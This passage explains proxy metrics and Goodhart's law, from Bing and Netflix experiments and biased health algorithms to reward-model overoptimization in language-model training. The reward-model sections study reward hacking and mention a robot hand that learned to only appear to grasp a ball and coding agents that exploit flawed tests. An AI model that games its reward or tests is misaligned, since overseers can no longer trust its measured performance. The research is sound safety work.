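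A faithful rebuild would not have exposed the problem. By definition, a reproducible build can start from either a repository or an archive, so two people who both started from the archive could have produced identical malicious binaries. They needed to compare the archive with the repository. That comparison would have required some care, because release archives often contain generated files that are missing from the repository for ordinary reasons.

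The build environment also mattered. In *CVE-2024-3094*, a discussion on the forum of NixOS, another Linux system, participants reported that the same archives produced clean binaries there because the malicious script stopped when it did not find certain conditions. Testing the NixOS binary would therefore not have shown whether Debian's was clean.

Over several weeks, Freund noticed that remote logins used a lot of processor time and that a debugging tool was reporting memory errors. He found the code by investigating these symptoms, not by comparing archives. In his measurements, a rejected login took 0.8 seconds with the altered library and 0.3 seconds without it. He first suspected Debian's package and then traced the problem to the original project.

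A binary can match the right source and still not work. A perfect rebuild of sensor 7.11 from CrowdStrike's source would still have supplied 20 inputs. Debian checks separately whether packages' builds are reproducible and whether the packages pass their tests. Since early 2026, it has also run the tests when it rebuilds a package without changing its source, because a new compiler or library can change how the program behaves.

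## Bing's search metrics and a hospital score built on cost

A wrong number in a definitions file caused the CrowdStrike outage, but correct numbers can also mislead people who use them to judge something else. When a bug in an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave people very poor results, Microsoft correctly measured increases in both searches and revenue per person.

### The bug that raised Bing's revenue

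Bing tries out changes in A/B tests, which randomly assign each user to the current version of a service or to a changed one. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, report that a bug in one such test raised distinct queries per user by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Two of the main long-term goals of Bing's executives were to raise its share of all searches and its revenue per search, so the bug looked like a great success by these figures.

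People who didn't find what they wanted had to search again. They also clicked on more advertisements, because the ads looked more relevant beside bad results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices. Its revenue goes up at first, but customers gradually leave.

To find a better measure, they split the monthly number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

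A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. These invented figures show how the total can rise while people use the search engine less often:

| | Users | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Queries per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal results | 1,000 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 10,000 |
| Poor results | 1,000 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 11,040 |

The number of users can't show which version is better, because the experimenters decide how many people see each one. Queries per session are ambiguous. More of them may mean people are struggling, while fewer may mean people found the answer quickly or gave up. Sessions per user are easier to interpret because satisfied people come back, so Kohavi and colleagues made them a key part of how Bing judges experiments. They also advised against treating a change that raises revenue as a success if it lowers sessions per user.

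They assumed that better results bring people back. Bing later tested this by making its results worse on purpose, in one of the experiments reviewed in *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026). Users put more effort into rewording their queries, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

Sessions per user is still a proxy. For example, someone who gives up on a search and tries again an hour later adds a session. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count the tasks people brought to Bing, but they had no good way to identify those tasks.

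Sessions per user are also hard to measure precisely. A longer experiment usually has a smaller margin of error because more people take part. As a percentage of the average, the margin is roughly proportional to

(standard deviation / average) / √(number of users)

For sessions per user, the standard deviation grows faster than the average as the days pass, which cancels most of the benefit of the extra users. Over 31 days, the whole expression changed by less than 10%. Bing can get a more precise result only by including more users each day.

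A metric can also rise because the counting has changed. In another Microsoft experiment, extra code slightly delayed each click on a search result, and recorded clicks went up. Some browsers cancel the message that reports a click when the user leaves the page, and the delay gave more messages time to arrive. Better counting would have fixed that problem, but it would not have helped with the bug, because people really were searching more.

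### Why companies use proxies

Companies mostly want to know how a change will affect their business over months or years, but they can rarely wait that long. Sigerson and colleagues, who wrote up a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities, report that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. These experiments typically last three days to three months.

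The outcome may also be rare. A travel site's customers seldom book a trip, so the site looks for earlier signs that they intend to book. The usual obstacle in machine learning is cost. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk et al., 2026) discusses methods that estimate a model's benchmark score from a small subset of the questions. These methods save computing time, but recent work found that they fail for the best models.

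Even when a company can observe the outcome during an experiment, the effect may be too small to detect. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, a paper from Netflix, uses a standard formula for the number of people needed in each group:

n = 2ω(z + 0.84)² / τ²

Here τ is the size of the effect and ω is the variance between people. The value of z sets how often the company launches a useless change by mistake, and 1.645 corresponds to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

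Suppose 80% of a service's subscribers renew each month and a change would raise this to 80.1%. The variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the company needs about two million people in each group to detect the increase. If the same change raises the share of subscribers who click on a recommendation from 50% to 51%, the company needs only about 31,000 people per group to detect that. The smaller experiment is useful only if extra clicks are a sign of extra renewals.

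### Prentice's criterion and the surrogate paradox

Medical researchers call a proxy for an outcome a surrogate endpoint. A trial of a heart drug might measure cholesterol because waiting to count deaths would take years. *PROXIMA* (2026), a paper on the reliability of proxies, explains that in 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out conditions under which a treatment's effect on a surrogate can stand in for its effect on the true outcome.

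The central condition is that the treatment affects the outcome only through the proxy. Once someone knows a patient's proxy value, learning whether the patient had the treatment should tell them nothing more about the outcome:

P(outcome | proxy, treatment) = P(outcome | proxy)

Suppose a streaming service wants to know whether daily notifications help it keep subscribers. It assigns 1,000 people to each group and uses first-week activity as a proxy for still being subscribed after a year.

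| | Active in week 1 | Active people who stayed | Inactive people who stayed | Total who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notifications | 400 | 320 of 400 (80%) | 180 of 600 (30%) | 500 (50%) |
| Daily notifications | 500 | 350 of 500 (70%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 450 (45%) |

The notifications raised activity from 40% to 50%, and in both groups active people were much more likely to stay. Yet the notifications reduced the number of subscribers by 50. This is the surrogate paradox, in which the effect on a proxy has the opposite sign to the effect on the outcome.

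Prentice's condition fails in this example. Among active people, 80% stayed without notifications and only 70% stayed with them, perhaps because the notifications annoyed people whether or not they responded. If the condition had held, the effect on subscriptions would have been

(0.80 − 0.30) × (0.50 − 0.40) = 0.05

or a gain of five percentage points instead of a loss of five. The formula also shows why the condition rules out the paradox for a yes-or-no proxy like this one. If active people are more likely to stay, the first bracket is positive, so activity and subscriptions must move in the same direction.

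Correlation can't reveal the problem, because the gap between active and inactive people is 50 points in both groups. The same may well have been true of queries at Bing. People who like a search engine probably use it a lot, but forcing everyone to search more doesn't make them like it.

Correlations in ordinary usage data are even less reliable, because people with more free time may both use a service more this week and keep using it for longer. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, an internet radio service. Researchers compared the measured effects with estimates from several non-experimental methods. The estimates were often biased, and some had the wrong sign.

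Few product changes can fully meet Prentice's condition. A permanent change keeps affecting people after the experiment ends, so a first-week measurement can't capture all of its effects. Companies therefore tend to ask instead how often a decision based on the proxy matches the one they would have made from the outcome.

### How often the proxy gives the wrong decision

Most of the workshop's participants thought that an effect rarely changes sign between the short and the long run. The best figures come from Netflix, which compared predictions made after 14 days with outcomes after 63 days in 200 A/B tests. According to *PROXIMA*, the two were consistent 95% of the time, but the precision of the launch decisions was 79%. About one in five of the launches supported by the 14-day predictions was therefore a mistake, judged by the 63-day outcomes.

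Both figures can be true if most changes make little difference. If the company tested 1,000 changes and followed the proxy, it might launch 100 of them, 79 correctly, and miss another 29 that it should have launched. The proxy and the outcome would then agree on 950 changes, or 95%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a rule of never launching anything would agree with the outcome on 892.

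Nine weeks may also be too short. Sigerson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook switched off, for a group of users, some of the rules that keep low-quality posts such as clickbait out of feeds. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of the comparison group.

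Like the Bing bug, these changes altered the quality of what people saw. The workshop's participants named this as one of three situations where reversals are more common, along with games that push players hard to spend money and certain experiments with prices.

The evidence that reversals are rare is also incomplete. Companies tend to stop an experiment early if the first results are very bad, so they seldom find out whether those results would have reversed. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce.

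### Calibrating a proxy on past experiments

A company can use its past experiments to work out how much weight a proxy deserves. Chou developed a method for cases where the company can measure the metric it cares about, which he calls the north star, but only with a lot of noise. At Netflix, the proxy was clicks and the north star was plays. The method combines the two estimated effects:

score = a × effect on clicks + (1 − a) × effect on plays

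The company launches a change if its score is significantly above zero. The weight a lies between 0 and 1, and the aim is to choose the value that produces the largest gain in plays over many experiments. An approximate solution is

weights ∝ [Σ + (1 + z²) × 2Ω/n]⁻¹ Γ

Σ is a table of the variances and covariances of the true effects of past changes. It shows how much these effects varied and whether changes that raised clicks also raised plays. Ω is a similar table for the differences between individual users, which cause the noise. Γ is the column of Σ that relates each metric to plays, and n is the number of users in each group.

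The term with n in it acts as a penalty on noisy metrics, and it shrinks as the experiment grows. In an infinitely large experiment it disappears and all the weight goes to plays, since the company then has no reason to use a proxy. Chou's simulations include a proxy whose true effects have a correlation of 0.8 with those on the north star. For that proxy, the formula gives these weights:

| People per group | Weight on the proxy | Weight on the north star |
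|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 93% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 21% | 79% |
| 20,000 | 11% | 89% |

The percentages depend on the units of the two metrics, so they don't show directly how much each one influences the decision.

Chance can distort an estimate of Σ. If more heavy users happen to land in the changed group than in the other, both clicks and plays will look higher there. Across many experiments the two effects will then appear related, even if none of the changes did anything. One remedy is to split each experiment's users into two random halves and compare the effect on clicks in one half with the effect on plays in the other. The halves received the same change, but their chance errors are independent. When Chou did this with 15 A/B tests at Netflix, which contained 50 changed versions, the relationship between clicks and plays stayed much the same, so most of it was real.

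Clicks were far easier to measure than plays. About 60% of the changed versions had a statistically significant effect on clicks, compared with about 25% for plays. At the typical size of five million people per group, the method put 52% of the weight on clicks and 48% on plays. Below about two million it used clicks alone, and at 25 million it put about 90% on plays. The combined score had a higher expected gain than either metric alone at every group size Netflix had used.

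The simulations also showed what happens if a company relies on the proxy alone. If a change has no effect on the north star, a rule based on the north star mistakenly launches it 5% of the time, whatever the size of the experiment. A rule based on the proxy in the table launches it about 28% of the time with 1,000 people per group and 45% with 20,000. The rate rises because the change may increase clicks without affecting plays, and a larger experiment is more likely to detect that increase. As the experiment grows, the rate approaches 50%, because half of such changes increase clicks.

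These weights apply only to changes that resemble the past ones. A participant in the workshop gave the example of a company that finds that people who are active after 7 days also tend to be active after 60, so it starts sending them a notification every 7 days. Activity on day 7 goes up, but the old relationship with day 60 may no longer hold (a case of Goodhart's law). The company would need a new long experiment to find out. Plays are also a short-term measure, so the method can't show whether a change that increases them keeps people subscribed.

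### Cost as a measure of health needs

In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of a health-care algorithm that used patients' costs as a proxy for their health needs. According to the summary in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026), the algorithm systematically underestimated the needs of Black patients.

A model can make this mistake even if it predicts costs perfectly. Suppose a hospital offers extra care to patients whose predicted costs for the next year exceed $10,000. It spends $2,400 per chronic illness on patients in group A. Patients in group B find it harder to get appointments, so the hospital spends only $1,800 per illness on them.

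| Chronic illnesses | Cost in group A | Cost in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $9,600 | $7,200 |
| 5 | $12,000 | $9,000 |
| 6 | $14,400 | $10,800 |

Patients in group A qualify with five illnesses, but those in group B need six. The hospital could find this problem by comparing how many illnesses patients with the same score have. At a score of $10,800, a patient in group B has six illnesses, while one in group A has four or five. Checking the predictions against the hospital's accounts would not reveal the problem, because every prediction is correct.

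A model's label is the quantity it learns to predict. If the hospital changed the label from cost to the number of illnesses and offered extra care to everyone with at least five, patients in both groups would qualify on the same terms. More data or a more accurate model of costs would not have this effect.

The new label would be a proxy too. A hospital's records contain only diagnosed illnesses, and people who struggle to get appointments may have more undiagnosed ones. The hospital could check for this by examining a random sample of patients from both groups, whether or not they had asked for care.

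Coston describes similar problems in two other cases. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions wanted an algorithm to flag fraudulent benefit claims, but fraud depends on what the claimant intended, which is hard to establish. The department used inaccurate claims as the label instead, and these include honest mistakes. St George's Medical School based an admissions algorithm on its own past decisions, and the algorithm learned to screen out women and members of racial minorities. It would have looked accurate if the school had measured how well it reproduced those decisions.

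### Coston's test of what a model predicts

Coston proposes a statistical test of discriminant validity to detect this kind of mistake. Discriminant validity requires that a measure not capture something it isn't supposed to. A questionnaire about depression, for example, shouldn't mainly detect anxiety. The test compares how well a model predicts acceptable outcomes with how well it predicts an unacceptable one.

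One of her examples is a model for law school admissions. It uses applicants' undergraduate grades and their scores on the admission test to predict whether their first-year grades will be above the median. The acceptable outcomes are first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam, and the unacceptable ones are gender and race. The test has four steps:

1. Use part of the data to convert the model's score into a probability, separately for each outcome. A score designed for grades may be on the wrong scale for race even if it contains a lot of information about race.
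2. For each person in the rest of the data, calculate a penalty for each outcome, which is larger if the model gave a low probability to what actually happened.
3. Rank the outcomes for each person from the best predicted to the worst.
4. Check whether the unacceptable outcome ranks worse than it would if someone shuffled the penalties at random.

If it ranks worse, the model passes. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the model may be at fault or the sample may be too small.

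The model passed the test for gender, which was the worst-predicted outcome for 45.7% of people and the best-predicted for 2.4%. It did not pass the test for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91%. A second model, trained to remove information about race, did not pass the test for race either. Without the first step, both models would have appeared to pass it.

A weakness of the test is that its penalties depend on how common each outcome is. In these data, 93% of people are white. Suppose a score contained no information about anyone. The first step would give everybody the same probabilities, 0.93 for being white and 0.50 for having above-median grades. One penalty Coston uses is −ln(p), where p is the probability given to what happened. This penalty would be 0.07 for each white person's race and 0.69 for each person's grades. The useless score would therefore seem to predict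 race better than grades for 93% of people.

Something similar probably happened when Coston tested the law school model for family income. About 8% of applicants were in the top income category, and the model had a smaller penalty for income than for grades in 92% of cases. Yet its AUC was only 0.54 for income, compared with 0.65 for grades. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC doesn't depend on how common the outcome is.

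The concern about race doesn't depend on the penalties, because the AUC was 0.89 for race and 0.63 for first-year grades, the label the model was trained on. Some records are missing from the data, particularly for applicants who aren't white, so these figures may not apply to all applicants.

The same weakness could let a bad model pass. A score with no information will pass if the acceptable outcome is rare and the unacceptable one applies to half of all people. A fairer test would measure, for each outcome, how much the model improves on giving everyone the same probability, and then compare the two improvements.

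Coston also tested COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, with data from Broward County, Florida. The test did not show that the score predicted re-arrest within two years (AUC 0.70) better than it predicted being under 25 (AUC 0.69). Even a clear pass would not have shown that the score predicts reoffending, because re-arrest is a doubtful proxy for crime. The police don't detect every offence, and they are more likely to arrest people from some groups than people from others who offend at the same rate.

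A hospital could apply the test to a score like the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied, with measures of illness as the acceptable outcomes and high cost as the unacceptable one. Those measures would need to be independent of how much care people had received, or they might contain the same error as cost.

A score can also look better than it is when the proxy used to check it relies on the same evidence. Weon and Kang (2026), in *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans*, examined a score meant to detect when one language model refuses a request and another answers it. The score used the first 50 characters of each reply. Its AUC was 0.985 against a proxy that searched the same 50 characters for typical words of refusal, but only 0.592 against judgments of the complete replies. The two models had different stock openings, which affected both the score and the proxy but were weak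 evidence of whether a model went on to refuse.

People can disagree about what counts as a refusal, so Weon and Kang repeated the comparison with factual questions. They varied only the length of text that the score and the proxy shared. At 50 characters, the score's AUC was 0.184 higher when measured against the proxy than against the correctness of the answers. From 120 characters, the difference was at most 0.045. They recommend recomputing the proxy from text that the score has not used, which is possible only if researchers publish the full replies.

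## Reward models under optimization

Netflix uses clicks to choose between a few versions of its service. Developers of language models optimize much harder against their proxies. They train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and they use its scores to pick one answer out of thousands or to retrain the language model. Both methods favour answers that the reward model overrates, so even rare scoring errors can determine which answer is picked or what the language model learns.

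### From human comparisons to a target

To train a reward model, a developer shows people a question with two answers and asks which answer is better. The reward model is usually a language model altered to output a single number, the score. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, links the scores to people's choices:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Two outputs with equal scores each have an even chance of being chosen over the other, and an output that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

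The developer can then use the scores in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers to a question and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers and an algorithm adjusts it to make high-scoring ones more likely, repeating the process many thousands of times. The score started as a prediction of what people like but is now the target. Perkin-Elmer similarly polished Hubble's mirror until it matched a faulty template.

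The British economist Charles Goodhart described this kind of problem in a 1975 article on monetary policy, writing that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The wording most people now quote comes from a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version specifies how much pressure it takes for a measure to fail, or whether the outcome then gets worse or merely stops improving, and a developer needs to know both to decide how long to train.

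### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment

Measuring the effect with people would take a huge number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the people with a large reward model, which had 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth.

The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers kept a tenth for validation and used the rest to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized a language model's answers against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed. They set the original language model's average score to zero.

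To compare the results, they needed a measure of how far optimization had moved the language model. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

Q(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x, P(x) is the probability after optimization, and the sum runs over all possible answers. If a model used to answer "yes" half the time and now always does, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Best-of-n selection has a known divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues defined distance as the square root of the divergence, d = √KL, and found that these curves fitted the gold score R:

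best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on both the method and the proxy. In both curves, α describes the initial gain and β the later loss. The second curve can't be right for very small distances, because its slope approaches infinity as the distance approaches zero.

The researchers chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per question. They then tested it with up to 60,000, and the gold scores followed the prediction. This is stronger evidence for the curve than a good fit to data they had already seen.

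With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve gives these scores:

| Answers per question | KL divergence | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 2.9 | 0.81 |
| 100,000 | 10.5 | 3.2 | 0.61 |

The curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, equals zero. This is at d = α/2β, where the score is α²/4β. In the example, the peak comes at a distance of 2, or about 147 answers per question, with a score of 1. (A figure caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The proxy's score keeps rising after the peak, so a developer who watches only the proxy sees steady progress.

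Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked higher and fell more slowly. The constants changed smoothly with proxy size, which let the researchers predict the peak for each size. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing. Four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference.

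A language model with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both.

For the same improvement, reinforcement learning moved the language model much further from the original, as measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n selection did, so KL divergence is not a fair way to compare the two methods. Developers often add a penalty for KL divergence to keep the model close to the original. In this experiment the penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

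### What the gold model leaves out

The gold model is only a model of human judgment, so its scores can also be wrong. One question in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers to choose from, the proxy picked the correct one, "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 100, the proxy picked an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34. With 30,000, it picked a wrong answer about a pothole, which scored 0.55, the highest of the three. One riddle doesn't undermine averages over many questions, but it shows that the gold model can score a wrong answer above a correct one.

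The experiment measured the gap between the proxy and the gold model. Gao and colleagues pointed out another gap, between people's labels and what people want. In an earlier experiment, for example, a simulated robot hand trained on human feedback learned to position itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. The human labels were themselves a proxy, and a study that treats labels as the truth cannot detect this kind of error.

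The proxies and the gold model were all built on GPT-3 models, so they may have shared some mistakes. If so, the proxies probably agreed with the gold model more than they would have agreed with people, and the decline might start earlier when people are the standard.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide the ways a proxy can fail under pressure into four types.

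Regressional Goodhart occurs when a proxy equals the true value plus a random error, because choosing the highest proxy score favours candidates with large positive errors as well as those with high true values. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest candidate is rarely the best player.

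In extremal Goodhart, optimization reaches conditions where the usual relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limits. Gao and colleagues note that if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. They had seen optimized models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

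Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal, as when a teacher changes students' grades. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. Notifications can raise people's activity without keeping them subscribed.

Adversarial Goodhart occurs when an agent with different goals exploits the proxy. According to a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the reward. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for stronger models. Coding agents now do something similar when they exploit flawed tests.

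Gao and colleagues attributed the gap between the initial slopes of the proxy and gold scores to regressional Goodhart, and most of the later decline (the β term) to extremal Goodhart. A worked example shows why regressional Goodhart can't explain the decline.

### The best of 1,000 candidates

Suppose a language model writes many answers to a question. Each answer has a true value drawn from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). The reward model adds an independent error drawn from the same distribution:

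proxy score = true value + error

The variances of independent quantities add, so the proxy score has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average, so the highest proxy score averages about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6.

How good is the winning answer? The true value and the error have the same distribution and contribute to the score in the same way, so on average each accounts for half of it. The winner's expected true value is about 2.3. A perfect judge would have found an answer worth 3.24. If the averages are zero but the variances differ, the general formula is

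expected true value = proxy score × Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(error))

If the error had three times the variance of the true value, only a quarter of the winning score would be real.

A developer who knows the two variances can use this formula to correct the score, which is why *Embedded Agency* calls the regressional type the easiest to beat. But the correction multiplies every score by the same fraction, so the ranking stays the same and the developer picks the same answer, with a different estimate of how good it is.

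The formula also shows that an answer with a higher proxy score always has a higher expected true value. The gap between the proxy score and the expected true value widens as n grows, but more selection never makes the outcome worse on average. However, Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall, and concluded that the errors in their proxies must have violated the formula's assumptions. Either the errors were not normally distributed or another type of Goodhart effect also occurred.

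### Heavy-tailed errors

The result changes if the reward model is usually right but occasionally makes an enormous mistake. For example, it might score 999 answers in 1,000 perfectly and add a positive error to the other one. If these errors are large and varied enough, the misjudged answer with the largest error always wins. The winner's true value then depends on chance and averages zero, no better than that of an answer picked at random.

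The chance that none of n answers is misjudged is 0.999ⁿ. Multiplying this by the average true value of the best of n answers gives the last column below.

| Candidates | Winning proxy score, normal errors | Its true value, normal errors | Its true value, rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

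The reward model with rare huge errors is the better of the two with up to 100 candidates, but it is useless with 10,000, because they almost certainly include at least one misjudged answer. A developer who checked 100 ordinary answers by hand would have a 90% chance of finding no mistakes.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of the result in the table. If errors are independent of the true values and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of answers above a proxy-score threshold approaches the overall average as the threshold rises. An extremely high proxy score almost always comes from a huge error, because an extremely good answer with a moderate error is much rarer. If the errors have light tails and there is no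 limit to how good an answer can be, raising the threshold selects ever better answers.

Kwa and colleagues also showed that a penalty on KL divergence may not help. If the original model gives an answer once in a million tries and the reward model overrates it by 1,000 points, raising its probability to 1% adds about ten points to the average proxy score. This change produces a divergence of only 0.08 nats, compared with 1.4 nats for choosing the best of ten answers. When the reward model's error is heavy-tailed, large proxy gains like this are possible under any limit on divergence, however small.

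The researchers then looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models. In one test, they scored 16,000 texts written by a language model, and the scores were close to normally distributed. They also searched directly for texts that one of the reward models overrated. The highest-scoring text they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence for almost no gain in reward. These results suggest light tails, though the researchers did not measure the errors and doubted that they were independent of quality. If they are not independent, even light-tailed errors may do harm, for example when a reward model's error grows steadily with the length of an answer.

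El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail of the error distribution determines how selective one can safely be. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimization is useless and strong when it is harmful. They study the correlation between proxy and goal among only the candidates with the highest proxy scores. Suppose the correlation over all candidates is 0.99. If the errors are normally distributed, their approximate rule allows selecting as few as one candidate in 50 billion before the correlation at the top becomes very weak. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, they advise against selecting fewer than the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would then require an overall correlation of 0.99995.

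A developer therefore can't decide how far to optimize based only on a correlation measured on ordinary candidates. She also needs to know what kinds of errors occur among the candidates that optimization will select.

### The case for moderate optimization

Optimizing a proxy can improve the true objective, so Goodhart's law is not a reason to avoid it altogether. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold score rose before it fell. In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.25, choosing the best of ten answers per question achieves 83% of the greatest possible gain, and choosing the best of 100,000 still gives a better result than no selection. If the errors are normal and independent, more optimization keeps helping.

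It is hard to know where the peak is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how its location depends on the amount of training data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 test questions, they generated 8,192 answers.

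Their theory treats an answer's true reward as a random draw from a normal distribution. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, so they can't help anyone do better than pick the best of 2M draws. The average gain over the original model therefore has an upper limit:

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, and p is the share of answers relevant to any one question. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If K is much larger than the term containing M, the developer is optimizing further than the data can support.

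Returns on data diminish quickly under this formula. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the second limit only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The formula also suggests that the divergence K should grow with the logarithm of pM. Since best-of-n selection uses about log n − 1 nats, the number of answers per question, n, can grow roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons, pM.

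In the experiments with error-free labels, a curve based on √(log M) explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. But for the smallest proxy, a curve based on log M fit almost as well (0.990 against 0.992), and it fit slightly better when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels. The finding that returns diminish is therefore more secure than the exact formula. These results also depend on a gold model, and the researchers propose tests with human preferences as a next step.

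*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning on methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard, performance again rose and then fell. The curve fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n selection, had about the same error as the reinforcement learning curve, so the results don't show which of these two formulas describes the rise and fall.

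A developer can also select less aggressively with soft best-of-n selection, which picks an answer at random but gives higher-scoring answers a higher probability. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this with an artificial proxy that was correct except for the top 5% of 60,000 answers. With the best setting and about 50 or more answers per question, soft selection achieved a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary selection. Finding the best setting requires some measurement of the true reward, because always choosing the top-scoring answer would maximise the proxy score.

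### Repairing the reward model

Developers can also improve the proxy by collecting new human comparisons on the optimized model's answers, retraining the reward model and optimizing again. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning predicts that splitting the same total distance into k rounds adds βd log k to the gold score, if α and β stay constant. Using two rounds instead of one would add 0.69βd, a third round would add another 0.41βd, and a fourth another 0.29βd. The α term stays the same, so new rounds would not remove the effect of ordinary noise.

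Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 410-million-parameter language model. The later reward models were harder to exploit, and the gold scores improved. For most versions of the method, the gains shrank after the third round, which roughly fits the prediction. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked much better than the alternatives. Every version still had a small amount of overoptimization after four rounds.

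Another approach is to train several reward models and trust a score less when they disagree. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which cautious ways of combining the scores substantially reduced overoptimization, particularly with noisy labels. It also describes a 2022 study in which Gleave and Irving found that disagreement among their reward models was only weakly related to the models' errors, perhaps because they had trained all of them from the same language model. Knight and Leveson's experiment had shown that programs written by different students can share mistakes, and copies of one language model have much more in common.

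*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores with their probabilities, so that training can use a lower score where the range is wide. This should help with answers that the reward model overrates, but only if their score ranges are wide.

All these methods depend on which answers people check. People usually check a sample of the current model's ordinary answers, and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can fail. In its simplest example, a language model nearly always gives a good answer but occasionally gives one of many bad ones. The judge (any scoring method that takes less effort than human checking) mistakenly prefers the bad answers.

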